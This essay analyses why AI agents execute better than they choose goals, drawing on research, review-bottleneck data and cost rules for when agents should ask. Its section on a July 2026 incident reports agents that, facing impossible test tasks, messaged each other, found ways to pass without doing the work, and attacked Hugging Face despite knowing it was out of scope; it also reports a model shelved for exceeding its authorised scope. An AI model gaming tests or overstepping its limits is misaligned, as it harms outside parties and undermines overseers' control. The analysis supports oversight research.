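People usually learn judgment by seeing how their choices turn out, but a research project may take a year to show a result, nobody runs it twice, and luck affects whether it succeeds.

The number of outcomes needed can be very large. Suppose one way of choosing projects leads to success 30% of the time and a better way 40%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, each way needs about

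n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

projects, where p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates. That comes to about 350. Two teams that each finish four projects a year would need almost 90 years to find out which of them chooses better. An agent that rewrites code and times it can collect 350 results in days.

People face the same delay, which weakens this explanation. No researcher sees the outcomes of 350 of their own projects, yet some acquire good judgment, presumably by learning from other people's projects as well. Models can learn this way on a much larger scale. Tong and colleagues could train their model on hundreds of thousands of outcomes without waiting for any of them, because the citations had already accumulated. What the model learned still held for papers published later.

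Records of past research leave out projects that nobody ran, which may limit how good a model's judgment can become. But delay probably doesn't explain why models are behind people now.

If delayed feedback were the main cause, models should choose well when the outcome comes quickly. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues studied did not choose well, although better experiments would have shown them within hours whether an idea deserved more work.

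### Experts who disagree

A model can also learn by imitating experts, but this works badly when the experts disagree. The researchers who judged proposals for TASTE agreed barely more than half the time before discussing them.

Low agreement can hide a good deal of knowledge, however. Suppose one of two proposals really is better, and each expert independently picks it with probability q. Two experts agree when both are right or both are wrong, so they agree with probability

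q² + (1 − q)²

Agreement of 53% then means that each expert is right about 62% of the time (q ≈ 0.62), and a majority of 25 such experts would be right about 90% of the time. Real experts read the same papers and follow the same fashions, so their mistakes overlap and taking a majority helps less than this calculation suggests. Where they disagree because they value different things, there may be no right answer.

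Some institutions, such as journals, already pool expert opinions. *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences* (2026) describes models trained on records of which journals accepted which work. Editors often can't state what makes a paper good, an example of what economists call Polanyi's paradox, that people know more than they can tell. A model can still learn from the editors' decisions. But journals may favour incremental work and dominant approaches, and a model trained on their decisions may do the same. It is also unclear whether the method works outside the social sciences.

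Disagreement among experts makes judgment harder to teach and to test, but the TASTE results suggest that it does not fully explain the gap. Baig and colleagues selected the TASTE pairs for clear preferences, and on the 50 pairs for which another researcher had scored both proposals, that researcher agreed with the label 83% of the time. Most models still scored close to chance on the full set. GPT-5.6 Sol was one of them, although it was among the leading models on general agent benchmarks.

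### Facts that nobody wrote down

To plan the next quarter well, a manager may need to know which customer is about to leave and which engineer is tired of the payments project. People rarely write such facts down. If models lag at deciding because they lack this information, rather than the ability to decide, a good briefing should close the gap. A model that still chose badly after such a briefing would be evidence against this explanation.

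In *Mind the Gap*, Lu, Song and colleagues (2026) ran a small version of this test with leisure activities. They asked 176 people to imagine a room containing ordinary household items and invent at least three ways to pass the time there. They gave GPT-4o the same task, and in one condition they also gave it a participant's full psychological profile, including personal values and thinking style. In that condition, 74% of its proposals were mental and artistic activities, such as music and writing. Only 5% were relaxing or household activities, compared with 32% of the participants' proposals.

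Giving the model a person's profile clearly didn't make it choose as that person would. But GPT-4o is an old model, and a questionnaire leaves out most of what a friend would know. Human raters also found the model's activities more fun and more novel than people's, so its choices were not obviously worse.

In a larger test, *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gave agents running on six models the literature of four research areas up to the end of 2025. The agents wrote more than 90,000 proposals, which the researchers compared with papers published in those areas in 2026. A separate model judged whether a proposal and a paper shared elements such as a problem, a motivation or an approach, and rarer matches counted for more. The proposals matched the 2026 papers only 18% as much as those papers matched one another.

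Some agents had only a definition of their area and the literature to search. Others also received a topic, a map of the area's most common tasks and methods, or a topic plus access to other agents' proposals. None of these additions brought the proposals much closer to the human papers. The map made the proposals slightly worse by one measure, since in 19 of 24 comparisons the agents that had it were the least likely to cite the literature that people cited.

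The extra context all came from papers or other agents, so the study doesn't test the effect of unwritten facts. The 2026 papers were written by people who had talked to colleagues, seen unpublished results and read papers that appeared during the year. Missing information could therefore still explain some of the gap.

One result does suggest that agents lack ability in choosing what to work on. Zhong and colleagues counted the distinct tasks that DeepSeek-V4-Flash agents worked on in the field of automated research, comparing equal numbers of agent proposals and human papers. The human papers covered 200 tasks. Agents free to choose covered 36, and agents given the map, which lists common tasks, covered 39. When agents were given a topic and could see one another's proposals, they covered 192. The agents could evidently work on almost any task, but they chose from a narrow range even when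 they had the map.

Zhong and colleagues conclude that agents fail mainly at turning a direction into a concrete approach, which would mean the gap lies in choosing methods rather than goals. I think this underrates the trouble agents had with directions, because they came close to the human range only after someone assigned their topics. But agents were also weak on approaches. In the same field, DeepSeek's proposals with assigned topics and shared work reached about 16% of the human level on problems and 6% on approaches.

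Eleven reviewers then rated 96 proposals and 96 papers without being told which were which. On a 100-point scale, the proposals scored 4 points lower on presentation and 20 points lower on expected success. These results probably exaggerate the difference in judgment. The reviewers identified the proposals as AI-written 86% of the time, so the test was not very blind. Researchers also tend to drop ideas that fail, so the published papers had been through a selection that the proposals had not.

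Missing information still seems to explain part of the lag, especially for decisions inside a company. But it can't explain all of the lag, because in the *OptionWorld* tests of personal assistants, about half of the failures happened even though the assistant had the main facts in time.

### No practice at choosing

Models may also lag because they never get to practise deciding. During pretraining, the first and longest stage, a model predicts text that people wrote, and its predictions don't affect what it reads next. In later training it acts, but developers usually pick the tasks. If training strengthens only the abilities a model uses to earn its rewards, a model that never chooses a task won't get better at choosing one. On this view, the model needs control over its own exploration, from picking a question to seeing the result, as well as a better reward.

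Animal research has a well-known parallel. In the 1960s the psychologists Richard Held and Alan Hein let one kitten walk around a chamber while an apparatus carried a second kitten through the same movements. Both saw much the same things, but only the kitten that walked developed normal visual control of its movements.

The same design would work for models. One copy of a model would choose its own training projects, and an identical copy would receive those projects in the same order, scored in the same way. If the second copy then chose new projects just as well, a lack of control over exploration would not explain why deciding lags behind doing.

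The citation experiment counts against the strongest version of this explanation. Tong and colleagues' model learned to judge papers from pairs that other people had put together, without choosing a project itself. But judging between two ideas is easier than coming up with one, and their results on proposing ideas are less convincing.

They also trained a second model to suggest follow-up research, using a small version of the citation-trained judge to decide which suggestions to reward. A panel of three language models preferred the trained model's ideas to those of its untrained version 81.5% of the time. When an ordinary model without citation training supplied the rewards, the figure was still 73%, so most of the gain came from training against any model judge rather than from what the judge had learned about citations. Nobody carried out the ideas, so we don't know whether the preferred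 ones were better research.

### The case that models will catch up

Anthropic suggests that research taste may be another ability that models lack at first and later acquire. Models once could not explain why a joke is funny or solve linguistic riddles, and now they can do both. According to Anthropic, every ability it can measure has followed the same upward curve so far, including less tangible ones such as code quality. Consistent with this pattern, in cases where a researcher had gone off course, its models suggest a better next step than the researcher's a growing share of the time.

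The argument's weakness is that its examples come only from abilities that models used to lack and have since acquired. Anthropic itself says it is unclear whether today's training methods can produce good judgment about which problems to work on. It also describes a future in which more data and computing do not produce the judgment that makes a researcher great, though it considers this unlikely.

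Its other argument is that AI research needs little of this judgment. Ideas as important as the Transformer, the network design behind current language models, arrive years apart. In between, researchers mostly scale something up, see what breaks, fix it and try again. If Anthropic is right, models could speed up research a great deal without ever choosing problems well.

This makes the lag less important, but it gives no reason to expect the lag to end. The argument is most convincing where the next problem is obvious, as when a training run crashes. In much incremental research, the next problem is less obvious. A change improves one measure and worsens another, and somebody has to decide whether to keep it, investigate further or drop the whole approach. The agents in Kirgis and colleagues' study went wrong on decisions of this kind.

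### Karpathy's doubt

The Decoder's *Andrej Karpathy says humans are now the bottleneck in AI research* reports that Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, spent months tuning the training of a small language model by hand, then left an agent to work on it for one night. The agent found improvements he had missed. He concluded that researchers should take themselves out of the loop wherever an objective measure exists. But he doesn't expect the gains to carry over smoothly to work that is harder to measure, and says that "anything that feels softer is, like, worse".

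His example, in a March 2026 interview on the podcast *No Priors*, also involves a joke. He said the best models, when asked for a joke, still tell the one they told four years ago, that scientists don't trust atoms because they make everything up. Anthropic's example was explaining a joke, which is a different skill. An explanation can be right or wrong, and the joke is already there to examine. Telling a good new joke means choosing from an enormous number of possibilities, which is closer to choosing a research question.

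In a talk summarized in *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook*, Andrej Karpathy says that models improve fastest at work that software can check, because laboratories train them by reinforcement learning, which needs verifiable rewards. He also says he is becoming a bottleneck in knowing what to build and why it is worth doing.

Karpathy and Anthropic could both be right, because he doubts that judgment will improve as a by-product of better coding, while Anthropic expects it to improve by some means. The results on rewards for open-ended work support Karpathy's doubt, but the citation experiment suggests that direct training can improve judgment, which supports Anthropic's expectation.

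*IdeaTaste* offers some evidence for each side. The two models trained before 2026 matched human ideas at about 26% of the human level, compared with 14% for the four newer ones, so newer models had not moved closer to what researchers choose. But reviewers gave the lowest overall rating, 22.5 out of 100, to Llama 4 Scout, the oldest model and the best at matching. DeepSeek-V4-Flash got 47, close to the 49 that the human papers received. Each model's rating comes from only about 16 proposals, and none of the six models was among the strongest available in autumn 2026.

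The lag will probably shrink first for choices that many people have made before and whose outcomes are on record, such as which of two studies to fund. It should last longer for choices that depend on one organisation's circumstances, because there are fewer examples to learn from. A laboratory can train a model on millions of papers but on only a few dozen of its own past quarters.

### If models became the better choosers

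Whether people should choose the goals is a separate question, and it would become more urgent if models got better at choosing them. In *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It*, Heidari and Mohseni (2026) assume that AI is already more accurate, less biased and more efficient than people at the core tasks of science. They argue that people should still lead research, because one indispensable aim of science is for people to understand the world and use that understanding for their own ends.

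They derive a two-part test for handing a research task to AI. The first part, human understanding, requires scientists to still be able to explain, defend and contest the resulting claims without the AI, and to keep the skills to do so. The second, human direction, requires accountable people to judge which questions matter and what the findings mean. The public and its institutions set the goals and priorities of research, while researchers direct the scientific process.

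The test allows much of the research to be automated. AI can do most of the checking that a result reproduces, provided the researchers understand the result. It can also suggest research questions, but a named researcher has to answer for each one the team pursues, give reasons for it and have real power to reject it. A proof that software has checked but no mathematician can explain counts as "verified" but not yet "understood", and people may use it with that label. The wording of the test is itself an example of permitted AI use. Heidari discloses that it originated in suggestions by Claude, which she adopted with minor changes. This is acceptable under the test because she and Mohseni can defend the wording.

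The case for human direction has to hold even if an AI knows exactly what people value. Heidari and Mohseni compare this with an election. Even if a computer could predict the result with certainty, its prediction could not replace the vote, because the result gets its authority from citizens deliberating and voting. They argue that research priorities get their authority in the same way, and that people form their values partly by deliberating.

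*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) proposes instead that a good partnership gives authority to whichever component has earned it. Under this rule, the normative thesis holds only until a model has a better record than the experts, at which point the model should take over the choice.

Which principle is more convincing depends on the choice. The election comparison fits well when deciding whether to spend public money on malaria or dementia, because that means weighing some people's interests against others'. Once people have chosen malaria and settled which side effects are acceptable, which of a thousand molecules to test first depends mostly on which is likely to work. Heidari and Mohseni treat choosing among drug candidates as a judgment about what people care about, but for a choice like this a good record seems a better reason to grant authority.

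The election comparison is also weaker outside science. A company's managers get their authority from its owners rather than from voters. The owners could let a model plan the next quarter if they thought it would make more money, unless employees, customers or the law gave them a reason not to.

### The cost of refusing a better choice

The strongest objection to keeping people in charge is that it can lead to deaths. If research led by AI would find a cure five years sooner, patients will die during those years so that scientists can understand and direct the work. Businesses lose money instead, which is less serious but easier to count.

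Heidari and Mohseni reply that doctors can use a treatment before scientists understand it. Doctors used general anaesthesia for more than a century without a full account of how it works, and they still prescribe lithium without one. An AI could find a drug, trials could show that it works, and patients could take it while researchers study why. They add that when people use something nobody understands, they lose the ability to foresee and correct its harms.

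In extreme cases, they would suspend the requirement of understanding during the research. The stakes must be exceptional, the people affected or their representatives must agree through a democratic process, and the researchers must disclose the suspension and prioritize the results for later study.

These replies deal well with the cost of understanding but cover less of the cost of direction, which applies even in an emergency. Part of the answer is that people can keep the authority to choose and still accept better proposals. Heidari and Mohseni ask people to set the standards, adopt proposals for reasons they can state, and openly override those they disagree with.

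Suppose a fund supports 100 projects a year, and that 30% of a model's picks succeed but only 20% of the committee's. A committee that ignores the model gets 20 successes instead of 30. One that accepts 90 of the model's picks and replaces ten with its own gets 29 (27 from the model's picks and two from its own). Keeping the authority to decide loses ten successes in the first case and one in the second. The second committee may lose nothing of value if the ten projects it rejected would have succeeded at something the public didn't want.

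The objection about delay is harder to answer, because a committee has to meet even if it always agrees with the model. Heidari and Mohseni admit that their replies don't remove this drawback altogether. The objection is strongest when every week matters and the choice is mostly technical, as with the thousand molecules. In that case, a committee could agree in advance on the disease, the acceptable risks and the conditions for stopping, and let the model choose each molecule within those limits. The test seems to allow this, since people may delegate routine choices as long as they keep the authority to set standards and intervene.

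## What follows when execution outruns decision

When people choose the goals, agents have to wait for them, and the faster the agents work, the larger the share of a project's time spent waiting. If agents choose instead, a bad choice can waste a lot of work or cause real damage before anyone looks at it. Most organisations will leave some choices to people and others to agents.

### How much faster a project can get

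Take the time a project used to need as 1. A share d of it went to deciding what to do, and the rest, 1 − d, to doing it. If agents do their part s times as fast while people decide at the same speed as before, the project now takes d + (1 − d)/s. The overall speedup S is the old time divided by the new:

S = 1 / (d + (1 − d)/s)

Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law and use it to calculate how much faster a program runs when only part of it is sped up. Anthropic estimates that direction-setting makes up a single-digit percentage of its work, so 5% is a reasonable value to try.

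| Speedup of execution (s) | Speedup of the project if people need 5% of the old time | If people need 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 2x | 1.9x | 1.7x |
| 10x | 6.9x | 3.6x |
| 100x | 16.8x | 4.8x |
| Unlimited | 20x | 5x |

With d at 5%, no improvement in execution can make the project more than 20 times as fast. When execution is ten times as fast, deciding takes up over a third of the remaining time, so someone who used to spend two hours of a forty-hour week on decisions now spends almost fourteen.

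The 5% leaves out the time people need to check what agents produce. If checking raises the human share to 20%, the ceiling drops to fivefold. Anthropic says human code review has already become a bottleneck there, and that its employees now come up with far more ideas and tools than it can pursue.

The law assumes that deciding takes as long as it did before, but it may now take less time or more. A researcher who would have spent a day choosing between two experiments can now run both. However, ten quick experiments also produce ten results to interpret, and after each one the researcher may have to decide again whether to continue the project.

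The law also describes one project at a time. Someone with several projects can make decisions about one while agents work on the others. This avoids much of the waiting but does not raise the limit. If each project still needs a person for 5% of the time it used to take, that person can direct at most 20 projects in that time.

### A company that doubled its output

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company set its engineers the goal of using AI to double their output, measured in merged pull requests, within twelve months. A pull request is a proposed change to shared code, which a colleague normally reviews before it is merged. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 196,212 pull requests by 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. Among the 564 developers active for at least three months,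 monthly pull requests per active developer rose from about 21 in early 2025 to 44 in April 2026.

AI probably accounts for only part of this increase. The researchers compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI with colleagues' output in the same months. Their main estimate is that AI had multiplied output by 1.46 by April 2026, though two other methods give smaller and less certain gains.

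Reviewers couldn't keep up. The company's pull requests rose 3.1-fold, while the number of developers reviewing them rose only 1.5-fold. Pull requests labelled as AI-written took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merging than comparable ones without the label.

The company mostly dealt with this by having software do more reviewing. The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. Because the total number of pull requests had also tripled, the number that no person reviewed rose roughly ninefold.

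Approving a change means deciding that it is finished and worth having, so the company had let software choose some of its goals. Researchers have only begun to evaluate automated reviewers, as He and colleagues note, but the company used them because work arrived faster than people could review it. That pressure alone can evidently lead an organisation that starts with people in charge of the decisions to give up many of those decisions within a year.

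It's not clear that this did any harm. The share of pull requests that undid earlier changes did not rise. In the two weeks after an AI-written change went in, its author was no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature. Perhaps much of the old reviewing was unnecessary. But these measures mostly catch problems that appear quickly, and a bad choice of software library could take years to cause trouble.

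Open-source AI projects give weaker evidence of the same trend. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 2,135 code repositories. Throughout the period, people reviewed about 80% of the pull requests with no trace of AI. The rate for pull requests with such traces was typically about 8 percentage points lower. This gap disappears when the analysis is weighted by contributor, which suggests that a few prolific users of AI account for it. The review rate for what the study calls "fleet operators", presumably people who each run many agents, fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%.

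### From code to released software

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, measured how much of the extra coding reaches users. They studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the main site where programmers share code, and matched each person who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier. The table gives the increases 21 to 30 weeks after adoption.

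| Measure | Autocomplete | Agents that work alongside the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 228% | 741% |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 36% | 109% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 65% |
| Projects worked on | 14% | 26% |
| Releases | 10% | 20% |

For the tools measured on both commits and releases, the cumulative increase is about 140% in commits but only 30% in releases, which is a large drop. Agents that work alone on an assigned task add about another 34% to commits, bringing the cumulative increase to 180%. People often compare that 180% with the 30%, but the release figure excludes these agents because they can't publish a release themselves.

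Demirer and colleagues explain the drop with a model in which each stage of production combines the output of the stage before with human effort. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the two, which means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. Suppose a 1% rise in the incoming work raises a stage's output by θ%. If the incoming work then grows A-fold while human effort stays the same, output grows by a factor of

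[θA⁻³ + (1 − θ)]^(−1/3)

With θ at 0.5, doubling the incoming work raises output by 21%, and an unlimited amount raises it by only 26%. As with Amdahl's law, faster coding can't raise output past a certain limit. The real limit is probably higher, because developers who write less code by hand can spend more time testing and releasing it.

The later stages of a release involve a lot of routine work as well as human decisions. Eastwood's *AI boosts worker productivity* quotes Demirer as saying that some of the bottlenecks are "truly technical and mechanical tasks", which people have to do because AI isn't good at them. Delays from these tasks would reflect limits on what agents can execute, so human decisions wouldn't account for all of the holdup.

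The evidence from app stores has more to do with the choice of goals. Since mid-2025 the number of new apps has risen sharply in Apple's App Store and the Chrome Web Store, and more modestly on Google Play. Yet total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise on any of the four marketplaces studied, and a growing share of them failed to find a modest audience. We would expect this if apps had become easy to make but it was still just as hard to know which were worth making. Users may also need time to find new apps, and Demirer and colleagues can't tell these explanations apart.

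### Mistakes that nobody has seen yet

If agents make the choices and people look only afterwards, mistakes build up in the meantime. The average number that nobody has seen yet is

N = r × e × D

where r is the number of consequential actions per hour, e is the share of them that are mistakes, and D is the average number of hours before someone reviews an action. These examples use invented numbers:

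| | Actions per hour | Share that are mistakes | Delay before review | Unseen mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One person | 6 | 2% | 8 hours | About 1 |
| One agent | 60 | 1% | 8 hours | About 5 |
| Fifty agents | 3,000 | 1% | 8 hours | 240 |

The agents make half as many mistakes per action as the person, but fifty of them still leave about 250 times as many mistakes waiting to be caught. To match the person, the agents would need an error rate of about 0.004%, or someone would have to review every action within two minutes.

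The delay also grows when reviewers can't keep up. If people can review 1,000 actions an hour and agents produce 3,000, the queue grows by 2,000 every hour, and an action taken after eight hours waits sixteen more for review. Dropping the review removes the queue, but then a mistake goes unnoticed until it causes a problem.

An average error rate can be misleading when mistakes come in clusters. Fifty copies of the same model are likely to misread the same instruction in the same way, so weeks may pass with hardly any mistakes, followed by a day with thousands.

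How much this matters depends on the harm a mistake does. Often only the work itself is lost. One agent in Kirgis and colleagues' study wasted most of its time on a weak approach but harmed nothing outside the project. If an agent sends a confidential file to the wrong person, however, the damage is done before a reviewer can open the log. A shorter delay before review helps with the first kind of mistake, because less work is built on it. For the second kind, a person or an automated system has to check the action before the agent takes it.

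A simple rule follows for when an agent should ask first. Suppose waiting for a person costs w hours, a wrong choice costs c hours, and the person would always choose correctly. Acting without asking is then cheaper on average when

e < w/c

If waiting takes two hours and redoing the work takes six, the agent can be wrong up to one time in three. If a mistake does harm equivalent to losing 10,000 hours, the agent can be wrong only one time in 5,000. The same agent could therefore be ready to choose experiments but far from ready to choose which records to delete. Faster execution strengthens the case for letting agents make reversible choices, because redoing the work takes less time, but it doesn't reduce the harm from a mistake that nobody can undo.

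### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

Software can make fast, costly mistakes without a language model. On 1 August 2012, the American broker Knight Capital lost over $460 million because of a fault in the software that sent its orders to stock exchanges.

According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a technician had failed to copy new code to one of eight servers. That server still held a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The function had once counted the shares it traded and stopped when it had filled the customer's order. In 2005 Knight moved the counting to another part of the program and did not retest the function. When a new kind of order triggered it in 2012, it kept trading after the orders were complete. It turned 212 customer orders into over 4 million trades in about 45 minutes, or roughly 1,500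 a second, and Knight lost about $10 million a minute.

Knight's staff had chances to notice the fault. Before the market opened, the system sent them 97 automated emails that mentioned it, but Knight had not designed the emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. After the opening, senior staff saw a large position growing in an account with a $2 million limit. The limit wasn't connected to the orders, so they continued after the position exceeded it, and Knight had no procedure for halting the software when it malfunctioned. Knight agreed to pay $12 million to settle the charges (SEC, 2013).

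The case shows that software acting at a high rate can cause a disaster even when the response takes only 45 minutes, which would be quick in most businesses. As the SEC put it, speed "can turn an otherwise manageable error into an extreme event". The case is not evidence about how well models choose, because the order-sending software made no judgments.

A language model might have done better than Knight's old function, since it could have noticed that the orders were already complete. But unlike that function, it can also take actions that nobody programmed.

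### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Three outside researchers examined the agents' behaviour with OpenAI's permission and published their findings in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on the test and intended each to work alone. A fault in the test gave some of them impossible tasks. While looking for a way to pass anyway, agents discovered they could exchange messages. About 1,200 of them sent more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 took part in the attack, which began on 11 July, nearly three days after the first message.

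The agents seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the test was scored. They expected the scoring software to check how they had reached their answers, but according to METR they were probably wrong. Within hours of first making contact, they had worked out how to produce passing answers without doing the tasks, so they did not need the attack even to cheat.

The investigators also had too much material to analyze on their own. There were about 1,300 extremely long transcripts, and they handed much of the analysis to AI agents, which METR describes as often unreliable. METR also says a small part of the activity was missing from its data. The broad account is probably sound, but some details may be wrong.

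### Poor judgment, wrong aims or faulty containment

The incident seems to strongly support the claim that agents execute better than they decide, but that depends on why the agents acted as they did.

The agents had the facts they needed to make the right choice, which was to report that the task couldn't be done. They recognised that their tasks were impossible, and they joined the attack even though they acknowledged in their own reasoning that it was out of scope, meaning outside the systems and actions that their task authorised. This counts against the explanation that poor judgment kept them from seeing that they should stop.

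But judgment also includes giving each fact its proper weight, and the agents did this very badly. A person who knows that breaking into another company is forbidden, and does it anyway to pass a test, has terrible judgment. The incident supports the claim if judgment is defined this broadly, but such a broad definition makes it hard to separate bad judgment from bad aims.

Wrong aims seem the better explanation. The agents acted as if a passing score justified almost anything, which they might have learned from training that rewards scores. But wanting to pass can't fully explain their behavior, because some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others.

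The attack was possible because faulty containment let agents that should have been isolated communicate and reach an outside company, but this does not explain why the agents attacked. OpenAI appears to have treated both the test environments and the models as part of the problem. Fortune (2026) reports that it took steps to isolate the environments better and deactivated an unreleased model that had played a key role alongside GPT-5.6 Sol.

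Some of the agents' behaviour counts against the claim. One agent assigned work to hundreds of others and noted the risk of duplicated effort, and the group divided a large project into several lines of research. Choosing what to investigate and who should do it is close to choosing goals, and the agents did it well enough to reach results that none could have reached alone, although they should never have started the project.

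The incident is therefore weak evidence that models can't choose goals. It is much stronger evidence that they aren't ready to decide, because a developer can't rely on an agent that understands a limit and ignores it. The 700 were at most a few percent of the agents launched, but we can't use that share to estimate how often this would happen in ordinary work, because many of them had impossible tasks and they influenced one another.

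GPT-6.1 Astra is harder to interpret. Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved the model's public release, planned for October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope. OpenAI had earlier said that GPT-6 Astra was better at this than GPT-5.6 Sol. Either the improvement did not fully carry over to the next model, or it was not enough for a release.

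OpenAI found the problem in its own tests, so the main question is why the model acted as it did, rather than whether it was contained. The model may have misread vague limits, which would be poor judgment and would support the claim directly. Models do misread limits, though not always in a dangerous way. In the *OptionWorld* tests, an assistant held back from inquiries it was allowed to make. Alternatively, the model may have understood the limits and put the task first, as the agents in the Hugging Face attack did.

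One way to find out is to trace the behaviour back to training. The Decoder reports that METR wants independent investigators to ask whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour in incidents like the one in July. If they did, the developer accidentally taught the wrong aim and may be able to remove it by changing what it rewards. If a model still exceeded its scope after that, and its reasoning showed that it had sincerely misunderstood what it was allowed to do, the case that poor judgment was the cause would be much stronger.

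## System designs that keep doing and deciding apart

A developer may be able to train a wrong aim out of a model, but most companies use models that others trained and that they cannot change. These companies can still control which choices an agent makes alone, and several system designs do this by giving the agent more permission to act than to decide.

In an invented example, a company rents its servers and storage from a cloud provider for $500,000 a month. The finance director tells an agent to cut the bill by a fifth, or $100,000. The agent spends a morning reading usage records and finds five ways to save.

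| Measure | Monthly saving | If it was a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Switch off idle test servers | $30,000 | Someone switches them on again in minutes |
| Move applications to smaller machines | $30,000 | Moving them back takes a few days of work |
| Close the analytics service | $40,000 | It can reopen, but some reports will be missing |
| Sign a one-year contract at a lower price | $40,000 | The company pays until the year is over |
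| Delete backups older than a year | $20,000 | The data are gone |

An agent could carry out all five. But together they save $160,000, so somebody has to choose among them, and the instruction leaves that choice open. The finance director didn't say whether the website may get slower, whether the legal department needs the old backups, or whether the company will stay with this provider for another year.

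### The rule for asking

The agent can guess what the director wants, or it can ask. Let p be the chance that its guess about the goal is wrong, L the cost of having carried out the wrong goal, and c the cost of the interruption, which includes the director's time and the delay. If the agent acts on its guess, it loses L with probability p, so its expected loss is p × L. If it asks, and the answer settles the matter, it loses only c. It should therefore ask when

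p × L > c

This extends the earlier comparison between waiting for a person and redoing the work to cases where the agent may have misunderstood the goal.

Suppose interrupting someone with a question costs $50. The agent is 90% sure that nobody uses the idle test servers at night. If it is wrong, a developer loses an evening's test run, which costs $200. The expected loss is $20, so the agent should switch the servers off without asking. It is 98% sure that nobody needs the old backups, but if it deletes them and is wrong, the company loses records it was obliged to keep, which costs $500,000. The expected loss is $10,000, so the agent should ask about the backups even though it is more confident about them.

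Dividing both sides by L shows that the agent should ask when the chance of error is above c/L. This threshold is 25% for the test servers and 0.01% for the backups. No agent could credibly claim to be 99.99% sure of what a company wants, so for the backups it should always ask, without needing to estimate p.

Cheaper execution changes L, but only part of it. Let W be the cost of the labour spent doing the wrong thing and then undoing it, k the factor by which agents have made that labour cheaper, and D the damage that remains afterwards. Then

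L = W/k + D

Moving the applications to smaller machines and back might take $2,000 of engineers' time and leave no lasting damage. With a 10% chance of a wrong guess, the expected loss is $200, so the agent should ask. If agents do the same work at a tenth of the cost, the loss from a wrong guess, L, falls to $200 and the expected loss to $20, so the agent should go ahead. For the backups, the wasted work, W, is perhaps $100 and the lasting damage, D, is $500,000, so the same saving on labour lowers L only from $500,100 to $500,010. As execution gets cheaper, an agent should therefore ask less often, but only about work it can undo.

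The rule assumes that the answer removes all doubt. If a question removes only a share r of the risk, asking is worthwhile when r × p × L > c. A harder problem is that p is the agent's own estimate. An agent that has overlooked the legal department will put p close to zero and won't ask, unless L is so large that the rule requires a question anyway.

### Whether models notice what is missing

In a test similar to the cloud example, *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 69 kinds of maintenance work, such as deleting old code branches or shortening how long a system keeps its logs. Each instruction had 32 versions, which differed in how clearly they stated the intended action, how precisely they identified its target, and whether a mistake would stay contained or spread through a shared or live system. The agents ran without permission prompts.

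Vaguer instructions made the agents somewhat more cautious. They acted in 11 to 14 percentage points fewer runs with the vaguest version than with the clearest. But they acted almost as often when a mistake would spread (64.0% of runs) as when it would stay contained (65.5%). In terms of the asking rule, they responded weakly to a higher p and hardly at all to a higher L.

When the instruction named a unique target, 68% of the agents' actions were correct and within bounds. With the vaguest references, such as "the old one", only 9% were, and three-quarters affected the wrong target. The agents had usually inferred a plausible target from the surrounding files.

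How often the agents asked depended on the model and the software around it. DeepSeek-v4 asked in under 2% of runs and Claude Haiku 4.5 in about 40%. OpenAI's Codex-5.1-mini asked in 32% of runs within OpenAI's own agent software but in only 10.5% within OpenCode, an alternative. Ji and colleagues suspect that OpenAI's software gives the model an explicit tool for asking the user questions. If so, adding such a tool would be an easy improvement. None of these models is among the strongest of late 2026, and stronger ones may respond more to the stakes.

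In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) compared the effects of different kinds of missing information. They ran five models in four kinds of agent software on 48 tasks, for a total of 20,160 runs. The agents first got complete instructions, then versions in which the goal, context or constraints were vague or missing. With complete instructions, 76.5% of runs finished the task without breaking a rule. When the goal was missing, 12.5% did. When the constraints were missing, agents still finished 77.5% of the tasks, but every finished run broke at least one of the unstated rules.

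Expecting an agent to obey a rule that nobody gave it is less unfair than it may seem, because the agent could have asked. In three of the four kinds of software, agents asked questions in only about one run in ten, and they rarely asked about constraints. Nobody answered the questions during the test, so Huang and colleagues estimated the effect of an answer from the same system's results with complete instructions. They estimated that answers would have raised success from 12.5% to about 37% when the goal was missing, but only from zero to 3% when constraints were missing. Agents tend to notice a missing goal because it stops them from working, but they can keep working when a constraint is missing. The finance director should therefore mention the rule about backups at the start, because the agent probably won't ask about it.

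Agents ask many more questions when told to. *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) contains 100 tasks based on software jobs from the freelance site Upwork, each of which had paid at least $4,000. The agent received an incomplete request and could ask a simulated client any number of questions, but only before starting work. The software then had to pass every test. For two of the models, Li and colleagues also measured success without questions and with all the requirements supplied.

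| Model | No questions | Questions first | All requirements supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 6% | 49% | 75% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 5% | 39% | 71% |

Asking recovered 62% of the performance Luna had lost through missing information and 52% of what GLM had lost, which suggests that r is between a half and two-thirds. Even when given all the requirements, the models failed more than a quarter of the tasks, mostly because of errors in execution. GPT-6 Astra, the best of the nine models tested, passed 67% of the tasks after asking.

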